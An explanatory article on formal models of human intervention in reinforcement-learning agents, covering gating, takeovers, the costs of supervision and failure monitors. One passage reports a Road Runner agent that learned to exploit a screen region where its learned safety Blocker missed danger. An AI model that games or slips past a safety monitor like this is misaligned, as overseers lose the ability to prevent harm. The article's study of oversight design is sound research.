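# Formal models of the costs and benefits of human intervention on reinforcement-learning agents

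## Learned policies and what it means to override one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system to make decisions one after another. The system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Engineers use these methods to train driving software, robot arms and language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. All of these systems make mistakes, some of them serious, so a person often watches and steps in. For example, a safety driver may grab the wheel, or a programmer may halt a coding agent that is about to delete the wrong folder.

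Human intervention on a reinforcement-learning agent prevents harm, but it takes time and attention and sometimes blocks an action that would have turned out well. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built mathematical models that put the harm and these drawbacks on one scale, and have used them to determine when a person should intervene. In these models, the *agent* is the system that acts by a learned rule, and the *operator* is the human who watches it and can intervene. An *intervention*, or *override*, is anything the operator does that changes which action takes effect.

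### The decision process

Most of these models describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) define one by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. A hypothetical warehouse robot that crosses one aisle at each step can illustrate these parts.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In the robot's case, it is whether the aisle ahead is clear, crowded or blocked. An *action* is a choice the agent can make, such as crossing or stopping. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so the robot's odds in a crowded aisle are the same however it got there. A *reward* is the number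 the agent receives for what it does. The robot receives 10 for a safe crossing, −20 for a collision and 0 for stopping.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from now on. An *episode* is one run of the task. It ends when the system enters a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards.

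A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. "Always cross" is a policy, though a bad one. Two functions measure how good a policy is:

V(s) = the expected return from state s, if π chooses every action

Q(s, a) = the expected return from state s, if the first action is a and π chooses every action after it

Suppose the robot has a 0.2 chance of getting through a blocked aisle. Counting only that crossing, Q(blocked, cross) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, while Q(blocked, stop) = 0. Under "always cross", V(blocked) is also −14. Q is more useful to an operator than V because it gives the value of changing one action and then letting the agent return to its policy. The intervention advantage is the difference between the return with an override and the return without one.

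As Chi and colleagues note, at least one policy achieves the highest possible V in every state at once. An operator with the same information and aims could not improve on an agent that followed such a policy. Learned policies fall short of this, and Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, use the shortfall to identify where to intervene. An override can improve on the policy wherever some other action has a higher Q than the policy's own choice. They study chess with the usual roles reversed, so an AI overrides a human player, but the mathematics does not depend on which side is human.

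*Regret* is the expected return of a reference policy minus that of the policy in use, so a regret figure means little unless the reader knows the reference policy. The robot that crosses a blocked aisle has a regret of 14 relative to a reference policy that stops at blocked aisles.

### Gate and replacement

A supervised agent does not follow its own policy all the time, and neither does it follow the operator's. The standard way to write the combined behaviour is as a mixture:

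μ(a | s) = g(s) · πₕ(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) · πₐ(a | s)

Here πₐ is the agent's policy, πₕ is the operator's, and μ is the policy that results once interventions are included. The *gate*, g(s), is the probability of an intervention in state s. If the robot always crosses blocked aisles, the operator always stops at them, and g(blocked) = 0.75, then the supervised robot crosses one blocked aisle in four on average.

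*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018) describes the expert with this pair, a reference policy and a probability of intervening, and makes a yes-or-no draw at each step. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition for people who correct robot arms. The formula has lasted because it separates when an intervention happens, which the gate determines, from what happens instead, which is determined by the replacement, πₕ. An operator can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a tired supervisor may notice every bad grasp but correct it badly, while a skilled driver may notice a problem too late.

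What the gate takes as its input varies from model to model, and the choice matters more than the notation suggests. With g(s), the operator reacts to the situation. In Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, the gate I(s, a) also takes the agent's proposed action, and equals 1 if the operator rejects it and 0 otherwise. The mixture becomes:

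μ(a | s) = (1 − I(s, a)) · πₐ(a | s) + G(s) · πₕ(a | s)

G(s) is the probability that the agent, in state s, proposes an action the operator rejects. If the robot proposes to cross a crowded aisle 70% of the time, and the operator rejects every such proposal and accepts every stop, then G(crowded) = 0.7. This version fits software that can hold a command until someone reviews it, but it fits a moving car less well. Li and colleagues report a lag between a faulty action and the human's response, so the intervention can override a later action that was sound.

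Teegavarapu and colleagues let both the gate and the replacement depend on recent history. They had watched 8 people supervise a simulated robot through 24 runs and found that people stepped in when progress stalled over several steps. The quality of the action at the moment of takeover differed little from that of actions at other moments. A gate of the form g(s) cannot represent this behaviour unless the state includes recent progress, but it is still the most common form because it keeps the mathematics simple.

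### Block, replace, take over, stop

To *block* an action is to stop it from taking effect without substituting another. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in a grid of cells with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer sends no action to the environment, tells the agent that it is still in the same cell, and assigns a reward of −200 or worse. The agent cannot tell from its observations whether a person or the environment prevented the move.

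Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that "taking no action" usually counts as one of the available actions, typically a vector of zeros. On that reading, blocking an action replaces it with another that has its own consequences. Blocking seems to have no side effects in a grid because standing still there is safe, but a drone falls if its motors are set to zero.

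To *replace* an action is to substitute a different one for a single step. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did this with Atari games. A human watched each frame and the agent's proposed action, and sent a safe action to the game whenever the proposed one would have caused an outcome that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. Software can also make the substitution. Krasowski and colleagues compare automatic safety layers, some of which swap in a safe action while others "project" the proposed action onto the nearest safe one. Another design, masking, removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so there is nothing to override.

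A *takeover* lasts longer. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), a robot has to pick up a gear and push it onto a shaft while a person watches. When the gear jams, the person steers the arm with a hand controller, then returns control to the robot after judging that it can continue. This return of control is the *handback*. A takeover therefore requires one decision to begin and another to end, and *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives a separate rule for each. The model must also keep track of who last held control, particularly if it includes a switching cost, which is a penalty for each change of control.

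To *stop* an agent is to end its run. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats the emergency stop as one of the simplest kinds of expert interaction and models it as a probability of intervening for each state-action pair. In a Markov decision process, a stop can be a jump to a terminal state, but Li and colleagues object that nobody can instantly terminate and reset a physical environment. Software has a similar problem. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and separated interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the task environment or of some steps. They note that how well an interruption works depends on whether the system aborts actions already under way, finishes the current step, or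 needs to undo something, so a model that gives stopping a fixed value assumes that the handling of these actions is already settled.

### Who starts an intervention

The person or system that decides when to intervene can differ from the one that supplies the new action. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, classifies intervention methods by who makes that decision. In *human-gated* methods the operator decides and so must watch all the time, while in *robot-gated* methods a learned test triggers a request for the operator. In Hoque and colleagues' method, which is robot-gated, the robot requests a takeover when its surroundings look unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. They chose this approach because a few people cannot continuously watch a warehouse full of robots.

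A third controller, separate from the human and the machine, can also decide which of them acts. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020), a switching policy uses the state and who acted last to assign the next action to the machine or the human. It tries to minimise the sum of a penalty for what happens in the environment, a penalty for whoever is in control, and a penalty for switching. Regret is measured against the best possible switching policy for that particular human and machine, so the system can reach zero regret and still crash in fog if both of them drive badly in fog.

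An operator can start any of the four interventions directly. A third controller with the right access can too, but a takeover still requires the operator to pick up the controls. An agent can start an intervention only by submitting an action to the operator or requesting help. If it stops on its own, that is an ordinary action under its policy.

Software can also take over part or all of a person's role in operating the gate. Saunders and colleagues had a human block actions for about four and a half hours, trained a classifier on those decisions, and then let the classifier do the blocking. In some of the systems that Feng and colleagues studied, the user can write rules in advance for when the agent must seek approval, and the software applies them.

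Where several parties can act, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a record of who or what controlled execution, when control changed, and whether the recipient actually took over, because otherwise each side may expect the other to act. The mixture formula has exactly one policy acting at each step, so it cannot represent a handover in which the robot has given up control but the operator has not yet taken it.

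### Advice and reward feedback

Advice leaves the final choice with its receiver. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a machine that advises a human, who follows a suggestion a in state s with probability θ(s, a), the *adherence level*. If the human declines, the human's own policy picks among the other actions. The machine may also say nothing. An override is the extreme case θ = 1, where whatever the adviser sends takes effect. Chen and colleagues prove that raising adherence never lowers the best return the pair can reach, which makes sense because the adviser can always stay silent. The same distinction applies to ordinary software. A typed instruction not to touch a folder is advice to a language-model agent, whereas a permission system that blocks the delete command overrides the agent.

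Reward feedback comes after an action, so it can change what the agent does next time but cannot undo the harm already done. Saunders and colleagues tested this difference by comparing an agent whose catastrophic actions were blocked with one that could carry them out but was penalized for them. Without any oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games. Blocking reduced the number to zero in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent that only received penalties did much better than an unsupervised one, but its catastrophe rate did not settle at zero in any of the games.

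In Pong, the agent kept returning to the forbidden region because it forgot how bad the region was and had to relearn this by going back in. A weak incentive does not explain the result, since the penalty exceeded the best score that any agent reached. The experiment used 2017 algorithms on Atari games, so the rates themselves should not carry over to present systems. But an agent that learns only from its own trials still has to make an error before it can learn from a penalty.

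One human act can serve several purposes at once. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates taking control, which prevents harm, from the corrective action, which gives the agent an example to learn from. It also separates both from audits of finished work and approvals of changes. An audit of a finished run is not an override, because the agent's actions have already taken effect.

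### An illustration: the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot now gets an operator, who can stop it or drive it across an aisle by remote control. All the numbers are invented for illustration. With a reward of 10 for success and −20 for a collision, a crossing that succeeds with probability p has the value

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

and stopping has the value 0.

| Aisle | Robot succeeds | Value if the robot crosses | Operator succeeds | Value if the operator crosses, before cost | Value of stopping |
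|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Crowded | 0.80 | 4 | 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Blocked | 0.20 | −14 | 0.20 | −14 | 0 |

A one-step takeover carries a penalty of 2, in the same units as the rewards, which the operator's column leaves out. Each value covers a single crossing, so there is no discounting. The operator does better than the robot only in the crowded aisle, and human driving does not help in the blocked one. The table also assumes that the operator knows both success probabilities exactly and knows which kind of aisle lies ahead, which real operators do not.

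## What an intervention costs

In the warehouse example, a takeover costs 2 and the operator is otherwise free. Real supervision has more costs than that. *Watching* takes the operator's time even on a day when the robot makes no mistakes. *Acting* takes effort once the operator has the controls. *Delay* is the time the task loses while the operator decides and control changes hands. There is also *lost return*: an operator who blocks a good action gives up what it would have earned, which is 9.7 in a clear aisle. The net benefit of supervising a whole run is then

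net benefit = gain from good interventions − (w · T_watch + a · T_act + d · T_delay + lost return)

where each T is a number of time steps, and w, a and d are prices per step.

Unlike the other costs, the cost of watching has already been incurred when the operator decides whether to take over. It should not affect that decision, but it should affect whether to post an operator at all. Suppose one aisle in ten is crowded and the rest are clear. A takeover in the crowded aisle raises the expected reward from 4 to 8.5 and costs 2, for a gain of 2.5. If watching costs 0.3 per aisle, watching all ten costs 3, which is more than the takeover gains. The warehouse would therefore do better without the operator, even though each takeover is worth making once the operator is there.

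### Which costs the models include

The switching policy of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues minimises the sum of an environment cost, a control cost and a switching cost. If the human replaces a good action with a worse one, the environment cost includes the loss. The sum has no separate term for a human who is not driving but has to be ready to drive at the next step.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the operator in time steps:

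B = C · (L + I)

The burden on the human is C × (L + I), where C is the expected number of switches to human control in an episode, L is the time lost in switching to human control and back, and I is the number of actions the human takes per intervention. Four interventions of 20 actions each, with a latency of 5 steps, give a burden of 4 × (5 + 20) = 100 steps. The formula leaves out time spent watching the robot, on the assumption that the robot will call when it needs help.

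For language-model agents, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, use

U = r − 0.05 · (1 if a handoff occurs) − 0.01 · T

where r is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, and T is the number of steps. A handoff therefore costs as much as five steps, or one fortieth of the difference between success and failure. It goes to a stronger language model, so 0.05 is not the price of anyone's time. The watching is also automatic, and the controller needs 1.4 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. Leaving out the cost of watching is reasonable here, though it would not be if a person read every step.

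*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) divides the hours of human work that an agent saves by the hours a person spends planning the task, handling interruptions and reviewing the result. Loosmore argues that these three trade off, because information missing from the plan must be supplied later in an interruption or a review. The ratio assumes that the task succeeds, so it doesn't account for good actions that are wrongly blocked.

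| Model | Watching | Acting | Delay | Good action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues | No separate term | Charge per step of control and per switch | No separate term | Part of the environment cost |
| Hoque and colleagues | No term | Number of human actions | Latency of each switch | No term |
| Zhang and colleagues | No term; software watches | 0.05 per handoff | 0.01 per step | Part of the final reward |
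| Loosmore | Review time only | Time per interruption | The human's time to reorient | No term |

One family of models does include a cost for observation. In a *monitored* Markov decision process, a separate monitor determines when the agent can see its reward. The agent maximises the sum of the task reward and a monitoring reward, which can be negative. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which a button turns monitoring on, at a cost. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off and collect a reward that the agent never sees. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that an ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the reward is always visible and the monitoring reward is zero. These models concern what the agent can learn from, and they don't include anyone who intervenes to prevent accidents. A monitoring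 reward would also work for modelling the cost of supervision if the operator could intervene only while monitoring was on.

### What a count of interventions misses

A study by Hoque and colleagues shows how a model can mislead if it has no term for watching the robots. Ten people supervised three simulated robots that each had to thread a ring over a peg. With HG-DAgger, a human-gated method, participants watched all three robots continually and chose when to step in. With LazyDAgger, a robot-gated method, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. The two methods led to nearly the same number of interventions (10.6 and 10.0 on average) and the same average number of completed tasks (5.1). But with LazyDAgger, participants also found an average of 20.9 pairs of cards.

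With these averages, the burden formula gives 10.6L + 198 for HG-DAgger and 10.0L + 219.5 for LazyDAgger. HG-DAgger, which demands constant attention, therefore has the lower burden unless a switch takes more than about 36 steps of the 350-step session. The study did not measure the value of that attention, because nobody tried to play the game while monitoring. It does show that a better gate can improve several outcomes at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the researchers' own method, participants made 7.9 interventions, completed 9.2 tasks and found 33.0 pairs. The robots' mean idle time, which is a form of delay, was 25.8 steps, compared with 37.1 for LazyDAgger.

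Even the cost of acting, taken by itself, depends on the unit of measurement. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control in urban navigation, replayed 29 scenarios and varied how long the human kept control after each takeover, from 0.2 to 3 seconds. Longer takeovers reduced the number of takeovers, because one long takeover replaced several that would otherwise have followed, but they increased the total time under human control. A cost per takeover therefore favours long interventions, while a cost per second of human control favours short ones.

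Lost return is harder to measure because nobody observes what the blocked action would have done. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated it for their eight participants by comparing each correction with the robot's own action, using reference values from the task. The human's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so at least three in ten brought no improvement by this measure. The comparison assumes ideal behaviour after each action, which may undervalue a correction that gets a poorly performing robot out of a difficult position. Still, a model that counts every override as an improvement would overstate the benefit considerably.

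### An early attempt to automate the watching

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried to reduce the human time needed to watch an agent by training software to take over. Their analysis of that time is still useful.

Whenever the human replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one, the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward it would have got. The system stores every pair (s, a) of a state and a proposed action, labelled with whether the human blocked the action. A neural network called the *Blocker* then learns to imitate these decisions. Once it performs well on labelled examples held back from training, it replaces the human permanently.

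Two of the researchers watched the agents for 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. The agents then trained at full speed under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could still prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers; and in Road Runner, it was dying on the first level.

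The Blocker stops any action whose score passes a threshold, and the threshold determines how much return the agent loses to false alarms. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Under this procedure, lost return matters only if it prevents learning. The procedure seems to have been good enough in these games, since the blocked agents earned more than the agents that only received penalties.

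The scheme prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but achieved a low death rate in Road Runner only on a later attempt. An agent in Road Runner can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. After 16 million frames under an early version of the Blocker, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers looked through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. So after the human's first 4.5 hours of work, someone still had to notice that the Blocker was failing.

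The comparison agent, which was penalized but not blocked, never stopped causing catastrophes. The researchers traced this to forgetting by counting how often a Pong agent *attempted* catastrophic actions while the Blocker was in place. An agent that always chose its top-rated action made 0.079 attempts per episode while it was still learning, and none after they turned learning off. A person or program therefore has to monitor an agent like this for as long as it learns.

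### How rare mistakes make watching expensive

Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time C that a Blocker requires as

C = t_human × N_all = t_human × ρ × N_cat

where t_human is the time per label, N_all is the number of observations to label, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In contrast to the burden formula, this one charges for every frame the human looks at, whether or not anything happens. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

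0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The figure is this small because a new agent makes the mistake constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds

or about 110 days without a break. At eight hours a day, that is more than 330 working days spent teaching a network to recognise one strip of a Pong screen.

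Collecting examples of an agent's failures therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer. A better learning algorithm can even increase that time, because the agent stops making mistakes before there are enough of them to train the Blocker. Harder games also require more oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the oversight would take a year or more, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching.

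The extrapolation assumes that a person labels every frame and that examples come only from situations the agent happens to encounter. Later work relaxed both assumptions.

### Shifting the work to software

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends the Blocker with a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, the system simulates several steps ahead and estimates the chance of a catastrophe. If the chance is too high, a planner substitutes a safer action. This matters when braking takes time. In one task, a puck has a top speed of 0.025 and can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed, and a block at the last moment comes too late. The 2017 method worked when the puck could stop at once, but it was not effective in this task.

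Foresight also made labelling faster, at about 0.1 seconds per label, because the human only had to mark contact with the obstacle and did not have to judge whether a collision was coming. Xu and colleagues lowered ρ on purpose by hiding the penalties, so that the agent would not learn to avoid catastrophes too soon, and by starting some episodes close to the obstacle. This is sensible in simulation, but on a physical robot it would mean arranging near-collisions. Oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged walker.

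By 2026, robotics researchers were trying to automate the correction as well as the watching. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, start from the objective

maximise E[ Σ ( γᵗ r_t − λ_int · y_t ) ]

where y_t is 1 if a human intervenes at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ_int is the penalty for each such step. The discount applies only to the reward, so a late intervention costs as much as an early one even though a late reward counts for less. The objective charges for acting and has no term for watching.

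Their system tries to keep y_t at 0 by stepping in before the human does. It estimates the value V of the robot's situation and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

R_t = (1 − V_t) · Σ γ_rⁱ (ε − ΔV_{t−i})

The sum runs over the last K steps, ΔV is the change in value at each step, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. A single bad moment barely changes R, but a long stall raises it until a trigger fires. The system then searches past interventions for a similar failure, picks a promising state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards it. Waiting for a stall to develop delays the correction. In one memory-module insertion that took 42 steps, the trigger fired at step 13.

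Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene on a real robot arm with five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard. With HIL-SERL, a standard method in which a person supplies corrections, humans controlled 34.3% of the training steps and the trained robot succeeded 81% of the time. With UniIntervene added, human control fell to 14.6% and success rose to 88%.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, let the intervener learn during training too. A scheduler chooses between the robot's learned policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that combines ready-made movements. After a choice that lasts k steps, the scheduler receives

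R = Σ γʲ r_{t+j} − c_call − c_dur · min(k / K_norm, 1)

The penalty c_call applies only to the two kinds of automated help, c_dur penalises long stretches under one controller, and K_norm sets the scale for duration. Human takeover remains a safety override outside the scheduler's options and objective, so it incurs no direct penalty.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* presents a system that automates recovery from a single demonstration. Humans controlled 0.77% of its training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, 18.84% for the original UniIntervene, and 14.29% for the method of Liu et al. (2026). The system also had the highest success rate, at 89.67%.

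These are large reductions in human control, but most of the interventions still take place. Automated help and human control together made up 56.04% of the steps, nearly all of it automated. Much of the human work also moved to an earlier stage, because someone had to build the program of ready-made movements. Success fell to zero on both tasks tested without that program. The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. On whiteboard wiping, HIL-SERL required human control for 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.11% in the second, while UniIntervene required it for 10.9% in both.

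Most importantly, the measure counts the steps humans control but not the time they spend watching. The longest training run, on a task of moving a ring, lasted 131 minutes, and humans controlled 0.30% of its steps, or about 24 seconds. If an operator had to stay ready to use the override throughout, that person still spent 131 minutes supervising. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends that anyone making a claim about autonomy specify which decisions software now makes reliably and where the supervision went. *UniIntervene++* automated routine corrections, but a person remained responsible for rare and dangerous failures.

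### Putting attention and collisions in one unit

All of these objectives subtract human effort from task reward, and it is fair to object that the two have no common unit, since an hour of attention does not equal any number of collisions. If a designer simply picks λ_int, the "optimal" amount of intervention follows from that choice, and the mathematics makes it look more precise than it is. The models in the table also differ in whether they measure effort in steps, handoffs or hours.

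It sometimes helps to check whether the exact cost of an intervention affects a decision. Zhang and colleagues compared a controller trained on the results of interventions with one that intervenes whenever failure looks likely, under 25 combinations of costs. The trained controller did better under all 25 in a simulated household and under 23 in a set of simulated science tasks, so a designer can choose between the two without knowing the exact costs. The decision whether to employ an operator at all usually depends more on those costs.

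Another reply is that people already set a penalty per intervention, implicitly, when they set a budget. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats human attention as a limited budget and has the agent request help only when learning stalls or gets worse. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021), in which software overrides a human, connects budgets to penalties by adjusting the penalty per intervention until the intervention rate meets a target. The resulting penalty is the one the budget implies. This makes the trade-off explicit but does not justify the budget, which may reflect only how many people were available.

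Past choices can also reveal a price. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the probability that a person intervenes as

P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

where a_h is the action the person would take, a′ is what the person expects the robot to do, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The effort cost c is in the same units as Q. In the crowded aisle, the operator's crossing is worth 8.5 and the robot's is worth 4, a difference of 4.5. If the operator takes over half the time, c must be 4.5, more than twice the 2 that the example assumed.

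Korkmaz and Bıyık set c from a budget as well. In their simulations, they tune it to keep interventions below 30% of steps, and they do not use the formula to measure anyone's costs. Measuring c from real behaviour would also require knowing what the operator expected the robot to do. An operator who trusts the robot too much rarely intervenes, and an analyst could easily mistake that trust for a high cost of intervening. Past overrides cannot be used to estimate the cost of watching either, because the operator was already watching when each choice arose. Decisions about whether to watch, such as how many robots a company assigns to each operator, would be better evidence of that cost.

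## What an intervention is worth

An intervention is worth making if it improves the expected return by more than it costs. The *intervention advantage* measures the improvement:

A(s) = Q(s, intervene) − Q(s, continue)

Q(s, intervene) is the expected return if the operator steps in at state s. Q(s, continue), the continuation value, is the expected return if the agent carries on. In the crowded aisle, a takeover has an advantage of 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, which is more than its cost of 2. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference and notes that the test depends on whether the returns already include the cost of intervening. If they do, the advantage only has to be positive. Otherwise, it has to exceed the cost.

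### Who acts afterwards

Both returns depend on who acts after the intervention, so the model must specify this. Suppose the operator has steered the robot to a junction. The direct route leads into a crowded aisle, while a detour that carries a penalty of 3 leads to a clear one. An operator who will keep driving should go direct, because that is worth 8.5 and the detour is worth 9.7 − 3 = 6.7. An operator who is about to hand back control should take the detour, because the robot would get only 4 from the crowded aisle. For the same reason, Narayanan and colleagues value a chess move by how the human player is likely to continue.

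Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, make a different assumption. They compare the agent's proposed action a with the action of a backup policy, and assume that the backup policy controls every later step in both cases:

extra risk = R(s, a) − R(s, backup)

R is the discounted probability of an accident. The system overrides the agent when the agent's action would add more than a fixed amount of risk compared with the backup policy. If the backup is the operator's driving, the extra risk in the blocked aisle is zero because the operator and the robot are equally likely to crash there, so the system does not intervene. Wagener and colleagues consider this an advantage over rules based on R(s, a) alone, which keep intervening where the backup policy cannot help.

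The same issue arises when a controller learns from the results of past interventions. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose what kind of action an agent should take next, such as asking the user a question or making a change that cannot be undone. Their training data gave the result of one such intervention, after which the original agent finished the task, so the data do not capture the combined effect of repeated overrides. To limit overrides, the researchers made the controller stop intervening for the rest of the task once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the average score improved for all three sizes of agent they tested. Of the five limiting rules they compared, only this one still had a positive effect after they reweighted the results by task type. This is consistent with the data being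 valid only for occasional interventions, though frequent overrides may also do harm in other ways.

### Failure risk and advantage

Many monitoring systems estimate the probability that the agent will fail and intervene when this risk passes a cut-off. In the warehouse, risk and advantage do not rise together:

| Aisle | Risk that the robot fails | Advantage of a takeover, before cost | Advantage of stopping | Best choice |
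|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 0 | −9.7 | Continue |
| Crowded | 20% | 4.5 | −4 | Take over |
| Blocked | 80% | 0 | 14 | Stop |

No single cut-off on risk correctly determines when the operator should take over. With a cut-off below 20%, the operator also takes over in the blocked aisle, which costs 2 and gains nothing, since stopping there is worth 0 and crossing is worth −14 whoever drives. With a cut-off above 20%, the operator does not take over in the crowded aisle, the only place where a takeover helps.

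A cut-off on risk works when the intervention is worth the same everywhere. Suppose the operator can only stop the robot, and stopping it is always worth 0. If q is the risk of failure, a crossing by the robot is worth 10 − 30q, so the operator should stop it whenever q is above one third. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer at a fixed cost. In the later theory of *learning to defer*, the system can instead pass a case to an expert, who also makes mistakes. It should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The system should not always defer the cases it is least certain about, because the expert may find those just as hard.

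The value of an intervention also depends on whether anyone can still undo the error. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that has opened the wrong file with one that has emailed the wrong person. The two agents may be equally likely to fail at their tasks, but opening the wrong file is much easier to recover from.

With coding agents, a high risk of failure can even be a sign that an intervention will not help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary agent that faces equal numbers of easy and hard problems and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine in ten of its failures are on hard problems, where a retry works only 10% of the time, compared with 90% on easy problems. An alarm that responds to difficulty therefore triggers retries mostly where they rarely work.

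Real alarms seem to behave similarly. Shi and Assunção studied seven language models on 500 software problems. They measured how well predictors identified failures by AUROC, the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run gets the higher risk score. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictors that used the agent's steps reached about 0.62, while a score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed at the problem reached 0.92. Once they accounted for the difficulty of the problem and the general ability of the model, using the agent's steps added nothing measurable. They tested fairly simple predictors on one benchmark, so better ones may exist, but a high AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor has detected something going wrong in a particular run.

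A good predictor can also make an agent worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, built a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that undid the agent's last action, or added a warning, when it predicted failure. On a set of multi-step questions, undoing actions cut the success rate of one model from 64% to 38%. They explain such results with three rates. Let q be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of the agent's successes that interventions turn into failures. Then

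change in success rate = q · r − (1 − q) · d

Setting this to zero shows that interventions help only if q > d / (r + d). The change in success rate is the advantage averaged over all tasks, counting each success as 1 and ignoring the cost of intervening.

For one model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a trial on 50 tasks gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so the agent had to fail at least 82% of the time for interventions to help. It failed 89% of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. The formula correctly predicted a gain, but the estimate of d is rough because an agent that fails 89% of 50 tasks has only five or six successes to disrupt.

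### When a score is sufficient for the decision

A risk score with two cut-offs would solve the warehouse problem. The operator could leave the robot alone below 10%, take over between 10% and 50%, and stop it above 50%. This works only because each kind of aisle has its own level of risk. Suppose some aisles contain a fallen box, which the robot gets past 20% of the time and the operator can steer around 95% of the time. A takeover there is worth 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 after its cost. The risk is 80% in both the boxed and the blocked aisle, so no rule based on risk alone can take over in one and stop in the other.

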